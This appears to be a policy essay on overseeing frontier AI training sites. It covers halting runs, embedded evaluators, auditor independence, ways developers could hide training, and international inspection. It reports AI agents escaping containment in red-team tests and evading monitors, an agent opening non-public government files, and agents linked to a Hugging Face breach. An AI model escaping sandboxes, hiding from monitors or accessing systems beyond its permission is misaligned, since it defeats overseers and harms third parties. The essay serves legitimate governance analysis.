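During part of those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own setup. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses, and it barred internet access when training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also said that an agent could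 not trivially exploit any of the routes to the internet while hiding from its monitors.

Those findings are the best public evidence that a short pause can be useful, although they come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood reported other weaknesses in October, but they had found these in a separate review earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

OpenAI could make these discoveries only because it kept some models running. An order to switch off every chip at a site, or to stop all of a company's frontier inference, would have prevented the agents from testing the defenses. In August, the company also moved its safety work to the new secure systems first so that work could restart early. If officials want a halt to produce evidence about a model, they have to exempt the machines that test it.

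### The case for a halt that only delays

A delay is most useful before the developer finishes the model. Until then, the developer can still change the training, and fewer people have a copy to lose or misuse. In the worked example, officials who intervene on day 60 would have 40 days before the model is complete without a halt, and at least 100 with one.

Investigators could use that time, because finding out what happened can take weeks. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and published its technical report 37 days later, on 26 August, so a two-week pause would have ended long before the report came out. With the run halted, investigators could also test checkpoints from different dates to find out when a behavior began, and the developer could go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared.

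In a hundred days, a judge could hear the company's objections, and officials and the company could agree on what tests the model must pass. Two governments might also settle a narrow dispute if they were already talking. A hundred days would not be enough to build the neutral facility that many inspection proposals need, or to license and hire a verifier under the FRONTIER Act.

The main objection to halting one site is that other developers would keep working. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the compute used for frontier training rises by about 30 percent in 60 days. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that stopping becomes harder every month, because chips spread and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. A halt at one company would not stop either trend. If that company was the most careful one, the delay could help a less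 careful rival finish first. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its own commitment to pause, it raised the case of a single developer pausing.

That objection is strong if the whole field will soon create the same danger anyway, but weaker if the problem is specific to the halted run, such as a fault in its training tasks or a model that has learned to get around its monitors. Officials often won't know which they are facing until someone has investigated, and that is a reason to stop the run for a few weeks.

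The terms for restarting probably matter as much as the length of the halt. A fixed period gives the company little reason to do more than wait, and OpenAI's brief stop in early July ended before its staff understood the problem. Instead of setting a fixed period, officials could require the company to explain what went wrong and pass an independent test before resuming. The order would still need an end date or regular review by a judge, because no test can prove a model safe and a cautious official could otherwise keep the site idle indefinitely.

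## Whether companies and governments would cooperate

A halt requires a government willing to order it and companies willing to comply. The best reason to expect both is that so few parties are involved. Heim and Pilz estimate that around a dozen companies have enough compute for frontier models, so a regulator could get to know each one, and each company could monitor its main rivals.

Several of these companies have also asked for oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger regulation in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder, he wants qualified outsiders to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. In September he asked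 the whole industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic also obeyed the June export order, and OpenAI has twice paused training voluntarily.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the version that took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

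Anthropic's calls for regulation could still be sincere. A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses, and the public gains little if a rival builds a similar model a few months later. It could reasonably prefer a law that stops everyone. If so, the companies' statements are better evidence of how they would respond to a binding rule than of what they would do without one. A skeptic could answer that a company risks nothing by requesting a law that Congress is unlikely to pass, and that the draft bill Anthropic has circulated would make the government persuade a judge before blocking a model.

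On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in an attempt to get the companies to act together. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so the government can't penalize a company for ignoring it. It may still have had some effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's November announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, both cite the accord when explaining why the companies have given outsiders access.

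The companies that matter most to oversight may not be the most willing to cooperate. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed three companies, including xAI, which had dropped from fourth place to seventh. xAI, now SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

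On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee-like access". If these evaluators can see training records and talk to engineers, they can learn much of what power meters and chip counts don't show.

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-level access to six people from METR. They have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions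 in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story on NDTV. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

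OpenAI has moved more slowly and offered less. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
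| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behavior | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
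| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. The work was due to start in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

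The limits on conversations are probably the most serious. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, reports that if an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An engineer worried about a training run would therefore have good reason to keep quiet, especially after OpenAI fired three safety employees, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during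 an outside safety collaboration. The three have since said that the company is retreating from Altman's promise.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavorable. So the public should at least be able to tell a thorough assessment from a heavily restricted one.

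METR's assignment at OpenAI also comes closer to watching a training run than anything officials can do now. METR can sample checkpoints from the run and read records of how the model behaved and what the company's monitors flagged. But neither company appears to have given an evaluator the power to stop a run, and the evaluators don't work for the government. Transluce's unredacted findings, for example, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. By contrast, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would also report to the government.

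### Auditors who need the companies' goodwill

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters.

METR accepts no compensation for these assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR depends on the companies for that access, because nobody can assess an unreleased model without its developer's permission. A developer could invite someone else next time if METR annoyed it.

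METR has accepted terms that give companies control over what it publishes. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic's October terms, which give it no veto, are a clear improvement, but the company offered them voluntarily and could offer worse ones next year.

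Auditors also need enough time and people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

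Governor Newsom's panel of experts in California has proposed two main remedies. The state would license auditors and revoke the licenses of those that were not independent or competent enough. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies pick their own.

Assigning auditors has worked elsewhere. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The experiment gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, paid those auditors from a central pool, and had other inspectors recheck part of their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

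Frontier AI would be harder to audit. A second inspector can measure a chimney again, but there is no equally simple way to recheck a judgment about whether a model is deceptive. Few organizations can do the work, so random assignment might mean choosing among only three organizations. Central payment would do little for METR, which already refuses payment. Auditors like METR need a legal right of access so that a company can't punish a critical report by denying further access.

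### What governments learn only from companies

A government that relies on company disclosure may learn about a problem late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among a series of admissions that followed the revelations about Hugging Face, so the public apparently heard about it only after another incident had put OpenAI under pressure. Knowing where OpenAI's data centers are would not have helped Australian officials, because an agent visiting a website uses a tiny share of a large data center's power, and a satellite picture taken that day would have looked normal.

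Newsom's panel would shorten California's deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. A shorter deadline would help once a company knew it had an incident, but it would help less in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where staff saw early warning signs without recognizing what they meant. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could give the state a source other than the company's management.

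METR's work at Anthropic is a more detailed example. In an 11-week investigation that predated the embedded team, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had also completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

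METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. An official who tracked every chip and megawatt at Anthropic's sites would therefore have missed it. The official might have suspected that large training runs were under way, but could not have known how good the resulting models were.

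Even then, the public got only part of the evidence. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and make the risks worse. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a government agency that can protect secrets.

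Under voluntary policies, companies also decide whether they have crossed their own safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Honest experts with the same data can disagree about such a threshold.

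This kind of access also doesn't cover the whole field. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR their most capable internal models to study, but xAI did not take part.

### Whether the US government would want to act

President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 29 September, the day of the accord, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves.

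It has also defended a training site's power supply in court. SAN, a news site, reports that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power xAI's data centers in Southaven and nearby Memphis. The NAACP alleges that xAI is running dozens of turbines without the required permits. The company started with 18 and had nearly 60 by June 2026. Residents complain of constant noise, lost sleep and falling property values. The Justice Department argued that the turbines were too important to national security to stop, and Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests".

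The dispute was about air pollution, so it doesn't prove the government would protect the site if a model there were dangerous. Officials might take a threat to national security more seriously than noise and nitrogen oxides. But a developer could use the government's own argument against a later shutdown order. The company's conduct also bears on whether it would cooperate, because if the claims are true, it more than tripled its turbines without the permits.

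The administration has shown it will act against an AI company. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's chatbot, after the company asked the Pentagon to rule out autonomous weapons and spying on Americans. The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In March a federal judge found that this was probably unlawful retaliation, and the government appealed. Commerce sent Anthropic the export-control letter on 12 June, about five days before the Justice Department's filing in Mississippi.

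These cases suggest that the government is willing to intervene but inconsistent about when. It acted against a company it was quarreling with and protected one whose site it considered a military asset. This inconsistency is a poor basis for an emergency power, because a developer on good terms with the White House could expect leniency and one on bad terms could dismiss an order as political.

State governments may lack either the jurisdiction or the will to restrict the largest training sites. California's leaders want shutdown authority, but none of the five largest sites are in the state. Mississippi hosts turbines that power the largest site, and its governor wants them to keep running.

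### Large sites are easy to find and expensive to stop

The features that make a site easy to regulate also make it expensive to stop. A gigawatt campus has permits, a substation or power plant, and a well-known owner with much to lose by defying a court. It also has customers, lenders and shareholders who lose money whenever it stops. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity that Anthropic is renting, a 60-day halt of that capacity would interrupt about $6 billion of Anthropic's business. SpaceX raised $75 billion from investors in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI have filed to sell shares too. As more people invest in these companies, an official who orders a halt would have to disappoint more of them.

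Governments also become customers. SAN relays reports that more than 100,000 people on top-secret government networks were still using Claude after the president ordered agencies to stop. If a president can't easily get his own agencies to give up a model, a Commerce Department official will hesitate to shut down the site that serves it.

Regulators sometimes act against even very large companies. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei offers as a model for AI oversight, grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, at enormous cost to one of America's largest exporters. But it acted only after two crashes had killed 346 people and after China and the European Union had grounded the plane. It had also let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

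An AI regulator may have to order a training site to halt before anyone has died, based on test results that the developer disputes. This would be easier if the order didn't interrupt service to paying customers and if Congress had already defined the conditions for issuing it. Halting a smaller site would cost far less, but officials would have more trouble finding it.

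## Training outside the known sites

The last of the seven premises is that a developer can't avoid oversight of the known sites by secretly doing the same training elsewhere. It might build a large site in secret, divide one run among several smaller sites, use chips in a country whose government doesn't object, or train at a known site and describe the job as other work. These options differ a lot in what they cost, how much computing power they waste and what evidence they leave.

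### A large site built in secret

Chips would run as fast at a secret site as at a declared one, but the site would be hard to hide. A leading training run in late 2026 needs 500,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 400 megawatts even with efficient chips, and nearly all of that power would leave the building as heat. The site would also need suppliers for its electrical transformers and cooling equipment, and a large workforce to build it. *Transformer* concluded in March 2025 that the expense, the chip shortage and the scarcity of suitable sites made large secret data centers unlikely.

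That argument is convincing for a company in a country with public permits and a free press, but less so for a state. Epoch AI's analysts usually needed an announcement, a permit or a news report to know where to look, and a government could suppress most of those. A rival's intelligence agency would then have to find the site. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to do this without the other side's consent, but warn that its effectiveness is unclear and that third parties would struggle to check an agency's claims. The rival might be sure that a secret site existed but be unable to convince its allies without exposing a source.

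### Several campuses with one owner

Large companies already divide training among campuses and publicize it. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, according to Transformer. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins the company's Fairwater sites, and a manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* speaks of "a network of sites supporting that one job". OpenAI names both Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers among the machines it uses to train frontier models, though no single run may have used both.

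When companies spread training across several sites, they usually do it to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues for building smaller data centers near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, then running them as one cluster. The links between sites are expensive. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. Outsiders don't know how much efficiency is lost by training across distant sites, but companies still go to great trouble to build giant single campuses, so the loss is probably large enough to matter.

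Splitting a training run across several campuses does not hide it, because each campus is big enough to find, laying the fiber takes visible construction work, and one company owns or rents all the sites. Stopping the run is harder. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their results, so losing one site need not stop the others.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's method for distributed training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google used it to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across four regions of the United States. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits a second, and on standard tests the model matched one trained at a single site. If one data center failed, the run would lose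 that center's current share of the work and continue.

An order to halt one of four equal sites would therefore slow such a developer by about a quarter. A 12-billion-parameter model is small, and it isn't publicly known how well the method works at frontier scale. If it does work at that scale, officials would need an order that names the company or the run, as they already would for a developer with a spare campus.

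### Training over the internet

Training can also spread across machines that belong to many people and communicate over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the large companies' training because it has no central point of control, so officials have no operator to contact.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, March 2026) reports what appears to be the largest published run of this kind. Participants could join and leave freely, and each was expected to contribute at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

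Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B. The newest models probably used even more, perhaps 5,000 times as much if a leading run now uses five times Grok 4's hardware for a similar period. Covenant-72B performs similarly to Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6) and lower on a test of everyday common sense (80.6 against 84.3).

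0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025 and is now retraining it in public. But parameter count alone doesn't settle which run was larger, because compute also depends on how much data the model was trained on. The more recent run described in *Agora* (2026), from 14 May to 23 June, produced a model with 8 billion parameters using about 3.1 × 10²² operations, roughly a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total.

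Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute behind decentralized training projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. With another year of 20-fold growth, the largest decentralized run would have reached roughly 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, but no run near that size seems to have appeared. That makes the forecast look optimistic, though one slow year doesn't prove that the trend has ended.

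Epoch AI thinks slow connections are a solvable problem for decentralized training and that gathering enough chips is harder. It notes that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, around the scale of GPT-4's training. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI site. Splitting training across eight groups of machines instead of one reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 groups gives a factor of six. Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralized networks to reach the frontier this decade.

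A training run on a volunteer network is also hard to keep secret, because it has to recruit strangers. Covenant-72B's developers published checkpoints, and anyone could watch the run. Officials could easily learn of such a run and still have no good way to stop it, because they would have to find the participants one by one, possibly in dozens of countries.

A rich developer could instead own all the small sites and keep them secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale site, but that a training run split across small sites could get past current thresholds at a steeply rising cost. It also concludes that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together would make such runs detectable again.

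Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread across many sites than text prediction, because its machines need to exchange updates less often and most of them only generate attempts at tasks. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 groups of machines to train an existing 32-billion-parameter model this way. A developer that starts from a capable, openly released model and adds only reinforcement learning can skip the stage of training that most needs a large campus. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, told Transformer that researchers understood this kind of training less well, so it would be rash to put a number on the risk.

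### Chips in a permissive country

A developer that rents or builds a training site in a country with no interest in restraining it loses no efficiency and has no need to hide the site. Satellites can detect the site as easily as any other, but officials in the developer's home country have no power over it.

A developer that trains abroad would be storing its most valuable files where another government could seize them. Its engineers, offices and bank accounts may still be at home, and an order that binds the company would apply wherever the chips are. Moving the whole company would therefore protect it much better than moving only the training. The home government, or whichever government controls the supply of chips, can also restrict exports.

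Export controls don't stop all chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compares two sets of customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At a rough guess of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $3 billion would buy 75,000 chips, three-quarters of the number at the invented Harrow Flats campus. Smuggled chips may be scattered among many buyers, so the total doesn't show that anyone assembled them into one cluster. Still, the quantity is not trivial, and most of the chips had presumably arrived before the evidence became public.

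### Runs split or described as something else

The remaining option is to use machines that officials already know about and misreport the work. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), a paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, compares this with splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting rule. It considers developers who run the job as a series of smaller ones, divide it among several cloud accounts at once, or disguise it as work other than training.

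Their proposed defense rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record how much computing each job does and how much data its machines exchange, without reading the customer's code.
- Providers check who their customers are.
- Providers share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

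Each provider first sorts its jobs into training, possible training and other work. The test is deliberately broad, so a job counts as possible training if it is large or fast enough, or if its machines exchange enough data. Software then adds together each customer's jobs that could belong to the same project, including simultaneous jobs that send each other a lot of data. Three jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations each would all stay under a limit of 10²⁶, but their total would exceed it and trigger an inspection.

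Seferis and Fist argue that disguises don't help much against this test, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the computation that training requires. They would consider it enough for evasion to take three years or more, even if a forbidden run remained possible, because the model would be out of date by then.

The argument is sensible, but it rests on assumptions, and Seferis and Fist didn't test it on a real provider's records. It also requires information sharing that only partly exists. The software adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on identity checks that connect a developer with its affiliates. It suits rented machines better than owned ones, because a company can't act as an independent check on itself. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI all have large sites of their own.

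Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for a training run whose parts barely need to communicate. They thought such a run unlikely at frontier scale, partly because the experiments they knew of involved models with at most a billion parameters. Covenant-72B is more than 70 times that size, which weakens this reason, although its participants still exchanged data regularly. False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice, because the method treats a training job that sends data outside its cluster as suspicious, and companies that train across campuses now do this every day.

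For a developer with its own site, describing training as inference may be the easiest way to evade oversight. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried on a single chip slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which is a substantial burden but a much smaller one than building a second campus. During reinforcement learning, most of the chip time already goes to inference, so there is less to disguise. Someone watching from outside the fence would see a busy data center that does serve paying customers.

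### Following the chips and the people

The best general reply to these worries is Heim and Pilz's point that only a dozen or so companies have enough compute. The number of owners stays the same even if they spread training across more sites. A government can follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips go, and cloud providers already know which customers rent a lot of computing.

Some of this accounting is now public. Epoch AI tracks how many AI chips exist, who owns them and how much computing five leading developers use, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If such records showed a company buying a million chips while its known sites could hold only 600,000, officials could ask where the rest were.

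Finding one missing run would require very accurate records. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world had about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. The 100,000 used to train Grok 4 were 0.6 percent of that, so a count with an error of 1 percent could miss them. A run with 500,000 would use about 3 percent. National totals and sales estimates are much less accurate than that. A registry that tracked individual chips from the factory could be accurate enough, but it would need to include chips already sold, and smugglers wouldn't register theirs.

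Dividing a training run among many small sites also involves more people. Each building has a landlord, an electrician and somebody who replaces failed hardware, and any of them might reveal the run. A company probably could not keep all of them quiet for months. A state might, for the same reasons that state whistleblowers are rarer in general.

### Which kinds of evasion work

| Way around | Computing power lost | Most likely evidence | Effect on site-based oversight |
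|---|---|---|---|
| Secret large site, built by a company | None | Heat, power, suppliers, builders | Raises its cost |
| Secret large site, built by a state | None | The same, if a rival looks in the right place | Could defeat it |
| Several campuses with one owner | Probably modest | The campuses themselves | Raises its cost; a halt must cover them all |
| Many small sites with one owner | Rises steeply | Chip purchases, staff | Defeats it without chip records or informants |
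| Volunteers on the internet | Moderate to large | Public recruitment | Defeats a halt, but far below the frontier |
| Permissive country | None | The site itself | Defeats entry and halts, but not observation |
| Split jobs on rented chips | Little | Cloud records | Raises its cost if providers share records |
| Training described as inference | Little to moderate | Logs, sensors, staff | Defeats observation from outside; inspectors could catch it |

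Most ways of training outside the known sites would not defeat oversight of domestic frontier companies. If a government combined site monitoring with chip records, cloud reports and inspectors inside the largest campuses, an American developer would have few practical ways to train a leading model unnoticed. If the government monitored only the sites, the developer could at least hide the training by mislabeling the work. The list of known sites gives much less assurance against a foreign state.

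### The frontier and a fixed level of danger

The table assumes that a developer wants the largest model of the day. Officials may care more about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year as researchers find better methods.

A project called Marin shows that a large training run can now fit in a small room. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the nonprofit Open Athena began training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip systems for about three months and takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B. At Colossus 2's power per chip, Marin's 792 chips would draw about 1.7 megawatts.

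Marin is a public project. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open and live training run in history. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute. Grok 4's run used 185 times as much compute. But if methods have improved threefold a year, Marin's 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations would achieve what took about 7 × 10²⁵ in 2023, which is more than GPT-4 used, though Marin's developers may not have methods that good.

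Suppose training a model to a given capability now uses all the power of a 1,000-megawatt site. If the required compute falls threefold a year, and the chips and the length of the run stay the same, the same training will need 1,000 ÷ 3² = 111 megawatts two years from now. If it falls sixfold a year, the training will need 1,000 ÷ 6² = 28 megawatts.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
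|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 556 MW | 309 MW | 171 MW |
| Threefold | 333 MW | 111 MW | 37 MW |
| Sixfold | 167 MW | 28 MW | 5 MW |

Seferis and Fist use the threefold figure, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). That paper's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, so sixfold is just above that range. The data end in 2023 and measure how well models predict text, which is only loosely related to whether they can do something dangerous.

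Progress may now be faster. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic came mostly from sources other than compute, though a faster rise in scores doesn't translate directly into a fall in the compute needed. However, leading companies keep their best methods secret, which may delay the benefit to outsiders. Outsiders do seem to benefit eventually. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute.

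These rates determine how long a list of large sites stays useful. The new PJM registry covers customers that use at least 50 megawatts. A run that needs 1,000 megawatts today would drop below that threshold in about five years if the compute it needs falls 1.8-fold a year, two years and nine months if it falls threefold, and one year and eight months if it falls sixfold. Newer chips that do more work per watt would shorten all three periods.

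Legal thresholds have a similar problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws tied to the size of a training run would fit badly if progress came from other methods and more companies reached the frontier. He was writing when several laboratories were reportedly disappointed by their largest runs, but training compute has kept growing since. His point about growing numbers holds up better, since Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If officials keep that threshold, they will have more models to oversee each year. If they raise it as the frontier advances, they will stop overseeing models with abilities that worried them two years earlier. If they lower it to keep covering a fixed level of danger, the number of models will grow even faster.

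Site-based oversight can therefore keep working for frontier models but fail within a few years for models at any given level of danger, even if no developer evades it. In the meantime, it gives officials warning. If a dangerous ability first appears at a gigawatt campus and independent testers find it there, governments have perhaps two or three years to fix vulnerable software or tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders before a 50-megawatt site can train a model with the same ability. They lose that time if someone steals or publishes the weights.

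## Inspecting sites in other countries

A training site abroad is under another government's law, so an American court that can order SpaceX to open Colossus 2 can't order Huawei to open Horinger. The foreign government may also own the chips or have ordered the training run itself. Inspectors can enter only if that government consents, either in a treaty signed beforehand or under pressure at the time.

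If Harrow Flats, the invented campus with 100,000 H100s, were in a rival state, the government under suspicion would control both the ministry that reads the campus's electricity meter and the police who might otherwise protect a whistleblower. Satellite pictures would still be reliable, but *If Anyone Builds It* argues that checking what existing chips are doing requires physical access.

A rival would also want access in return. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database are all in the United States, so Washington would have to admit Chinese inspectors to them in exchange for visits to Chinese sites that appear much smaller. The United States might still gain more from the exchange, because American companies already publish a lot about their sites and outsiders know little about China's total capacity.

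### An agency backed by chip exports

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. He expects it to grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share results and methods, and run joint tests.
3. Governments agree on common standards at international summits.
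4. The agency checks compliance, at first by comparing companies' published documents with the rules and later by monitoring chips remotely.
5. The agency's auditors begin trial inspections of data centers.

Developers would notify their own governments before a frontier training run, and operators would report large data centers and large computing jobs for foreign customers. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, where they might examine randomly chosen racks for signs that someone had tampered with the remote monitoring.

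A country that refused inspections would lose access to advanced chips. Under a companion treaty modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would not export large quantities of these chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The country could buy them again once it complied. Belfield argues that chips go out of date too quickly for a country to stockpile them.

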